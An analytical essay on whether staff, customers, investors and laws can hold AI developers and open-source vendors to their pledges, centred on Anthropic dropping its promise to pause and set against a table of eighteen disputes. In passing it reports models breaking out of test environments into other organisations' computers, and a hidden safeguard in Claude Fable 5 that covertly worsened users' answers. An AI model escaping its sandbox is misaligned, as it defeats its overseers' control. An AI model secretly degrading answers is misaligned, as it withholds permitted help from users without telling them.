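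Many Anthropic employees may not have wanted to threaten anything. Karnofsky says a common reaction to the new policy was reluctant agreement that the change was necessary, with some sadness. He was well placed to hear what colleagues thought, though they may have been gentler with him because he was responsible for the policy.

Customers had even less reason to leave. Version 3.0 removed nothing they used, and a pause would have delayed the better models they were waiting for. The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5, by contrast, angered users because it could make their own answers worse. A customer who wanted to punish the company for dropping the pause could move to OpenAI or Google, but neither offered a firmer promise. Williams and Freund list a loss of trust among the effects of the change, but mention no customer or investor who threatened to leave.

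Investors would have borne much of the cost of a pause. By September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's valuation could approach $2 trillion. A shareholder who cared about the promise could sell, but the shares would pass to someone who cared less. Large investors could do more by refusing to invest more when Anthropic needed money, as SoftBank's condition for OpenAI showed. But they had a financial interest in Anthropic continuing to train models.

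### The resignations of 2026

The most widely read resignation announcement came more than six months after the policy changed. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on the first and largest stage of training, announced that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In his view, Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had to build superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.

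Coxon's departure is not evidence that dropping the promise to pause made people leave Anthropic. *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post (paddo, 2026), cites a report that he joined in July 2026, when version 3.0 of the scaling policy had already removed the promise. His published reasons concern the race between companies, and the passages quoted in news reports do not mention the scaling policy. The two subjects are related, because Anthropic had justified dropping the pause by pointing to less careful rivals, and Coxon objected to that way of thinking.

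*Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he also gave up money by leaving two months before his stock options would have vested. This makes his sincerity easier to believe, but Anthropic lost only one researcher, who had been there a short time and had set no conditions for staying.

Coxon's departure worked much better as publicity. By 13 September, the blogger paddo counted 169 million views of Coxon's first post, compared with about 6 million for Jan Leike's message on resigning from OpenAI in 2024. Paddo attributes the difference to people still inside the companies agreeing with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who stayed on as head of alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another team leader who stayed there, wrote that companies kept building because of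 commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". According to paddo, Amodei had published an essay the day before in which he supported pacing development but wrote that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon's exit led the company to discuss his concern publicly, but not to restore its promise.

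Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February, the month of the rewrite, but paddo describes Sharma's message only as the same kind of warning about safety. That is too little to connect the message with the promise to pause.

Nolan reports that a larger group, more than 1,300 employees of leading developers including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had signed a letter in July asking for tools to deliberately slow down automated AI development. Because the signatories work at several companies, the letter partly answers Anthropic's objection that it cannot slow down alone. Nolan's account mentions no threat to resign, however, so the signatories were using voice without exit.

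Both companies stopped some work that summer, after their models broke out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. Nolan writes that they took steps to pause training, while the Associated Press report in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) describes a pause in "some evaluations". If reporters who cover the industry differ on what stopped, an outsider would have struggled to tell whether Anthropic was keeping its old promise.

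### Breaches that outsiders cannot see

Anyone can see that a licence has changed, but checking whether Anthropic had broken its 2023 promise required knowing what an unreleased model could do, how good the company's security was, and whether training had continued. Anthropic held all of this information. It reviewed its first year under the policy and chose to publish the lapses it found, which is how the public learned of them. It had finished one set of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of others. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal.

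Anthropic itself often could not tell whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Karnofsky admits that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the capabilities that would trigger a pause. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements, but outsiders could not distinguish a company that gave in to such pressure from one whose models were safe.

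A company has less reason to keep a pledge if it might be able to hide a breach. If the probability that outsiders find out is d, the company's expected loss falls from p × L to d × p × L. In the invented software company example, L was 50 million dollars and G was 30 million. If the managers thought departure 80% likely, an open breach would cost them an expected 40 million, which is more than G, so they would keep the promise. If they also thought there was only a 50% chance of discovery, the expected loss would fall to 20 million, which is less than G, and they would break it.

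Anthropic withdrew its promise openly, when d was 1. Critics who punish every open amendment may therefore encourage the next company to keep its policy's wording and interpret it loosely, which is much harder to detect. Karnofsky similarly says that people should judge changes on their merits and not treat every revision as dishonourable.

Staff are the people most likely to notice a hidden breach. Anthropic promises them an anonymous way to report one and protection from retaliation, and it promises not to use contracts that stop them from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI's staff had no such assurance before May 2024. In July, Anthropic restricted its complete risk reports, which all staff with ordinary clearance could previously read, to a group of at least 200. The others receive a lightly redacted version. The company had grown and some of the information was very sensitive,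 but the change also left fewer people able to spot a problem.

Leaving may also come too late. Elastic restored an open licence after three and a half years, and its users regained most of what they had lost. But if Anthropic trained a dangerous model without adequate security and someone stole the weights, resignations would not get them back.

### California's SB 53

A law can punish a developer for breaking a public commitment even if no one leaves. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies in full to developers that train the largest models and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and then follow it. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic's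 July 2026 policy still listed SB 53 among the laws it had to comply with.

The law also addresses some of the secrecy. A large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework. It also may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing the gravest risks if they report a violation to the authorities, so these employees can report a breach without resigning first.

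But SB 53 would not have saved the promise to pause. The law requires a developer to follow its own framework, but the developer can change that framework, and even weaken it, if it publishes any material change within 30 days and explains the reason. Anthropic published version 3.0 of its scaling policy and explained the changes on the same day. It also keeps a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties, so it could rewrite its scaling policy without necessarily changing the text that the law requires it to follow.

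The penalty is also small. A developer earning $5 billion a year takes in $1 million in less than two hours, so a $1 million fine could not outweigh the cost of a pause lasting months. Being caught might still hurt the developer far more than the fine, particularly if it is about to sell shares or relies on its reputation for caution.

A legal duty to pause would also address Anthropic's complaint about rivals, because it would bind them too. Karnofsky agrees that "We can't leave this up to the companies", and Williams and Freund argue that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should campaign harder for strong rules. By withdrawing its promise, Anthropic may have made such rules less likely. Karnofsky has observed that legislators find it much easier to require what developers already do, and after February 2026 they could no longer point to Anthropic as a company that had promised to pause.

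## What separates the threats that worked from those that failed

Nobody who could leave Anthropic used that power to defend the company's promise to pause, whereas the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) and the users of NATS kept Synadia from closing its software. The table compares these disputes with the others. In it, "partial restoration" means people got back some of what the developer had promised or led them to expect, and "new concession" means they gained something they had not had.

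| Promise or expectation | Who could leave | Alternative | Threat before the decision? | Result | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redis: keep the BSD licence | Cloud companies, outside programmers | Valkey, eight days later | No | Partial restoration | Since May 2025 |
| Elasticsearch: open licence | AWS, other users | OpenSearch, two months later | No | Partial restoration | Since August 2024 |
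| Terraform: open licence | Competitors, users | OpenTofu, two weeks later | No | None | – |
| MongoDB: open licence | Cloud companies, users | DocumentDB, three months later | No | None | – |
| NATS: foundation control, open licence | CNCF and users | The existing open version | Yes | Deterrence | Since May 2025 |
| React: a licence without the patent clause | Apache projects, WordPress | Preact, Vue | No | New concession | Since September 2017 |
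| Stable Diffusion 3: a freer licence | Civitai, hobbyists | Older Stable Diffusion models | No | Partial restoration | About 13 months, then stricter rules on use |
| GPT-4o, 2025: continued access | ChatGPT users | Rival chatbots | No | Partial restoration | Six months |
| GPT-4o, 2026: continued access | ChatGPT subscribers | Rival chatbots, newer models | After the announcement, before the removal | None | – |
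| Claude Fable 5: no hidden limits | AI researchers, other customers | Rival models | No | Partial restoration | Since June 2026 |
| Meta: publish its best models | Llama developers | Chinese open models | No organised threat | Partial restoration, probably for other reasons | Since August 2026 |
| OpenAI: the nonprofit board's final say | Nearly all staff | Jobs at Microsoft | No | Staff defeated the board | Altman remains chief executive |
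| OpenAI: 20% of compute for safety | Safety researchers | Other employers | No | None | – |
| Google, 2018: no weapons work | AI staff | Other technology firms | Before the contract came up for renewal | New concession | Six years, eight months |
| Google, 2025: the same pledge | AI staff | Few rivals without military work | No | None | – |
| Anthropic: two limits on military use | The Pentagon, which opposed them | Rival models, after months of work | Yes | Anthropic kept the pledge | Since February 2026 |
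| OpenAI: no mass surveillance for the Pentagon | Users, staff | Claude | No | New concession | Since March 2026 |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | Staff, investors | No developer that would pause | No | None | – |

NATS is the only clear case of deterrence, and no dispute ended with the pledge fully restored. Six ended with it partly restored and six with nothing restored. In two others, those threatening to leave were not defending the pledge. OpenAI's staff wanted Altman back, and the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its limits.

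### What the developer would give up

A small gain from the reversal (G) is the condition that best fits the table. Facebook dropped a patent clause of doubtful value, OpenAI restored a model it was still running for software developers, and Anthropic made a hidden refusal visible. Developers mostly refused when they would have had to stop their research, hand over scarce chips or publish their best model.

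OpenAI's old board doesn't fit this pattern. Its members gave up their choice of chief executive, and most gave up their seats, because otherwise they would have lost nearly the whole staff. A large enough loss can therefore outweigh a large gain. Anthropic doesn't fit either. It kept its two limits even though it stood to lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more, perhaps because its leaders believed in the limits.

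Companies seldom publish what they expect to earn from a reversal, so an observer who sees one back down may reason in a circle and conclude that the gain must have been small. Facebook gave some separate evidence that its gain was small by giving up more patent protection than it had to. A proper test would require someone to estimate the gain before the outcome was known.

### Who leaves and where they go

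Losing people it can't replace should worry a developer most, and the revolt at OpenAI supports this. But software companies that control their own projects seldom depend on outsiders that much. *Before and After the Switch* (Lumbard, Mohammad Afzali and Link, 2026) compared contributions in the years before and after relicensing at four projects, including MongoDB and Terraform. It found no mass exodus of the core outside contributors, and the vendors' own staff made most of the commits in both years. Redis, which lost all twelve of its regular outside contributors, seems unusual.

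OpenAI's safety researchers were also hard to replace, but their resignations did not make OpenAI restore anything. OpenAI needed them mainly for work it no longer wanted to devote chips to. Individual ChatGPT subscribers are very easy to replace, yet OpenAI gave them back GPT-4o within days. So a developer's response may depend on what people ask for, and not only on how hard they are to replace.

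In the FOSDEM panel *Forked communities* (2025), Stephen Walli of Microsoft gave two conditions for a successful fork. The owner has to put the whole community at risk, and a respected member of that community has to volunteer to anchor the fork. Valkey meets the second condition well, since experienced Redis programmers led it. OpenTofu has survived for three years even though it arguably meets neither condition, since HashiCorp's licence hurt mainly its competitors and the fork's regular programmers had never worked on Terraform.

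Walli's first condition is more useful for predicting whether a fork will hurt the owner. He recalled that Microsoft used Elasticsearch throughout the company when Elastic changed the licence. Microsoft confirmed that it could keep using the software, and stayed. A vendor that writes its restrictions narrowly enough gives most of its large users no reason to join a fork.

Almost everyone who won something had a tolerable alternative, even if it was only an older version. GPT-4o's users in 2025 were the exception, because no rival could offer them the same model. Terraform's users had OpenTofu, MongoDB's had DocumentDB, and Llama's had several better models, but these alternatives were not enough. The forks of Elasticsearch and Redis probably worked mainly by making the restrictions less useful.

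People can also value an alternative without using it. Perforce, which owns the server management tool Puppet, stopped publishing ready-to-install packages and made development private, so some of Puppet's users started a fork. Ben Ford, who had worked at Puppet for about 13 years and was involved in the fork, told the FOSDEM panel that quite a few paying customers got in touch soon after the announcement. He said they didn't intend to cancel, but wanted the fork to succeed so that they wouldn't depend on a single supplier. A count of departures would miss these customers because Perforce lost no sales to them, but they will find it easier to refuse its next demand.

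### Warning and visibility

Four threats came before the decisions they concerned took effect. CNCF's refusal and the 2018 letter from Google's staff worked. The other two failed, as OpenAI removed GPT-4o on schedule despite the planned cancellation strike and Anthropic turned down the Pentagon. An early threat gives the developer a chance to change course, but these developers decided whether to do so for reasons other than timing.

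Late threats worked better than the three-part test for whether a pledge will hold would suggest, at least where the developer could easily reverse what it had done. OpenAI's board and Stability could, but HashiCorp had much less to gain from backing down once the fork was under way. People who want to reverse a decision have until it becomes hard to undo, which may be weeks after the announcement.

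Outsiders cannot respond to a breach they cannot see, such as OpenAI's failure to supply the promised compute. Most of the partial restorations followed changes that anyone could see, such as a new licence or a missing model. But HashiCorp's and MongoDB's new licences were also visible, and both companies kept them.

An owner can also take something away without changing the term that people are watching. *Why Memory Components Fail* (Dmitrenko, 2026) catalogues 29 changes that reduced what open source users could get, and 13 of them involved no new licence. For example, in February 2024 Buoyant, the sponsor of Linkerd, which manages traffic between the parts of a large system, left the code under Apache 2.0 but moved the stable releases, the ones that cautious companies install, into a commercial product. CNCF hosts Linkerd as well as NATS, so its ownership of a project does not prevent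 this kind of withdrawal. A promise that names a licence is easy to check because it is specific, but that also lets an owner keep the promise while giving users less.

### What the leavers want

The aims of the people who leave seem to affect what a developer concedes more than whether it concedes. AWS, the people building on Llama, and SoftBank each had the power to hurt a developer, but none used it to protect a pledge. AWS wanted to keep selling a Redis service and managed to by helping to build Valkey, so it had little reason to press for the old BSD licence. The people building on Llama wanted the best free model and found it elsewhere. SoftBank, whose money OpenAI needed, wanted the limit on profits removed.

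The NATS dispute ended differently because CNCF wanted what Synadia had agreed to, an open project under the foundation's control. The safety researchers at OpenAI also wanted the pledge kept, but there were few of them, and most of the people protected by Anthropic's promise to pause had nothing to withdraw.

### What eighteen disputes can show

These cases are a poor sample. Five of the eighteen concern OpenAI and three concern Anthropic, and each company's managers learned from the last dispute, so the cases are not independent. The sample also includes only disputes that somebody wrote about, so it would miss a small company that dropped a pledge, lost a few users and heard no more about it.

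Successful deterrence is even harder to find, because a manager who shelves a plan to relicense has no reason to announce it. One rare example is RedMonk's unnamed company, which reversed a licensing decision partly because of interest in Valkey. A manager from Red Hat, a large open source software company, described something similar on the FOSDEM panel. The manager said customers and partners were telling Red Hat that they didn't want to join projects that one company dominates, and some asked what would happen if Red Hat itself relicensed. People who stay away for this reason never become users, so a count of users who left would miss them.

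Missing the plans that managers abandoned makes threats look weaker than they are, while missing the obscure pledges that companies broke without consequences makes threats look stronger. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

Several of the better outcomes also have other possible explanations. Synadia may have expected to lose in court, Stability had new investors and a new chief executive, and Meta was responding to Chinese competitors. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI and warns that six cases can reveal patterns but not causes. In Rost's sample, the voluntary commitments of the leading developers combine the weakest institutions with some of the most capable systems, so it is impossible to tell which causes the trouble. The table has the same problem. Anthropic's promise to pause and OpenAI's promise of compute were both expensive,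 outsiders could not check them, and few people with any leverage cared about them. Any of these could explain why they failed.

### How often a fork follows

Counts that include the quieter cases are more useful for judging the odds. Using a dataset from CHAOSS, a project that develops measures of the health of open source communities, Foster found that only five of the roughly 18 projects that vendors relicensed between 2018 and November 2024 had produced a lasting fork. The five forks were OpenSearch, OpenTofu, Valkey, OpenSearch Dashboards (forked from Elastic's Kibana) and OpenBao (forked from HashiCorp's Vault). That is a little over a quarter, but all five were responses to decisions by just three companies. Walli guessed that there had been only seven or eight big forks in the whole history of open source up to about ten years ago.

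Dmitrenko surveyed a wider set of 105 data and AI tools for changes between January 2018 and May 2026 that left open source users with less. He found at least one such change at 25 of them, or 24%. The catalogue includes 16 moves to source-available licences, but only four forks and three cases where an owner reversed a change. One of the forks followed a dispute over governance, so at most three followed a new licence. The catalogue lists 29 changes that went ahead and one attempt, by Synadia, that was stopped.

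Of the 61 projects that a single vendor controlled, 23 had at least one harmful change, compared with 2 of the 43 that a foundation governed. Part of the gap follows from the definitions, because Dmitrenko counts a project as single-vendor only if one company can relicense it alone. Copyleft licences gave no protection in this group, because by definition the owner could relicense the project either way. About 40% of the copyleft projects had a harmful change, as did 39% of the permissive ones.

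The owners of the other 38 single-vendor projects could have changed the licence at any time in eight years, but they did not, and they did not take away anything else on Dmitrenko's list. Some may have feared a fork. Others may not have wanted to close anything, or may do so next year. If silent deterrence is common, it probably occurs among these projects, but nobody has asked their managers about it.

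Dmitrenko worked alone and did not choose the projects at random. He added six by hand, including three that had already had such changes, though in a sample of 105 this hardly affects the overall rate. He intended the rates to describe his sample, not all open source software.

### How companies score on voluntary pledges

No comparable count exists of AI developers' broken promises. The closest is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which examines the eight commitments that the White House obtained from 15 companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had hired outsiders to attack its models in search of flaws. Two of them separately scored every company on every question, using only what the company had published by the end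 of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The 17% figure fits the individual scores, because three companies earned two of the three available points and the other two can only have earned one each.

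A score of 53% does not mean that companies broke half their promises, because a company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose this gets no points. It may have good reasons for staying silent. High scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated pictures and sound, some of them because they made no models that generate either. Wang and colleagues gave credit wherever the commitments' vague wording allowed it, and they could not tell what companies would have done without the commitments.

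The details do suggest that companies respond to what customers want when nobody is threatening them. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which buyers want to know. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for catching employees who might steal a model, and few customers would cancel a subscription over the lack of one. The three companies with the highest scores were also the ones that gave a safety team too little compute, withdrew a promise to pause and dropped a ban on weapons work. A good record of disclosure is evidently a poor guide to whether a company will keep an expensive promise.

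### A threat that ended in a contract

Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, offered its users OpenAI's models for nearly four years. Elon Musk's company SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop supplying the models on 12 November and would not provide any new models before then.

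This time the developer, OpenAI, threatened to leave, and it was worried that a customer would break its promise to obey OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI said that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk took over, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are both now part of SpaceX.

OpenAI could act because its contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. It could therefore leave before finding out how the new owner would treat the old promises. Others in the table could have used such a clause, because they could only guess what a new owner would do. Civitai's founder feared what a future owner of Stability might demand, and HashiCorp's customers ended up dealing with IBM.

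Neither company depended entirely on the other. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cursor was already offering Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI division. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI could have kept some of the business, because developers could still have used its models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly. OpenAI extended the 12 November deadline when it arrived. The extension might have made the threat look empty, but a company would also extend a deadline if the talks were going well.

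The two companies announced an agreement on 2 December. OpenAI will keep its models in the tool, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, and will make its Astra models available to more developers and businesses. In return, the agreement sets stricter limits on how SpaceX and its users may use the models and their outputs, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The limits on outputs are probably meant to prevent distillation. OpenAI also said it was improving its own safeguards.

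Neither company disclosed the financial terms. The public accounts also leave out how long the agreement lasts, how OpenAI will check that SpaceX complies, and what it can do if SpaceX does not. The threat probably helped OpenAI get the new protections, since SpaceX faced a deadline for losing the models. But OpenAI also credited technical progress by the two teams, and it had its own reasons to stay in a tool that many programmers use every day.

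Most people in the table who won something got a public statement. OpenAI and SpaceX each got terms that the other has agreed to, which are firmer than a statement, though outsiders cannot judge how firm. Other customers who spend enough could bargain for similar protection, such as the fixed notice periods and unchanging use policies that ChatGPT and Civitai users never got.

Few people are in that position. OpenAI says it typically uses custom contracts for large partners like SpaceX, while a ChatGPT subscriber has to accept the terms OpenAI writes. Ordinary users need somebody else to make an AI developer keep its commitments, such as a foundation that owns the project's name or a state that enforces a law like SB 53. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its withdrawal would most affect the developers who used its models in Cursor. Those developers are not parties to the new agreement and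 cannot know when either company could end it.
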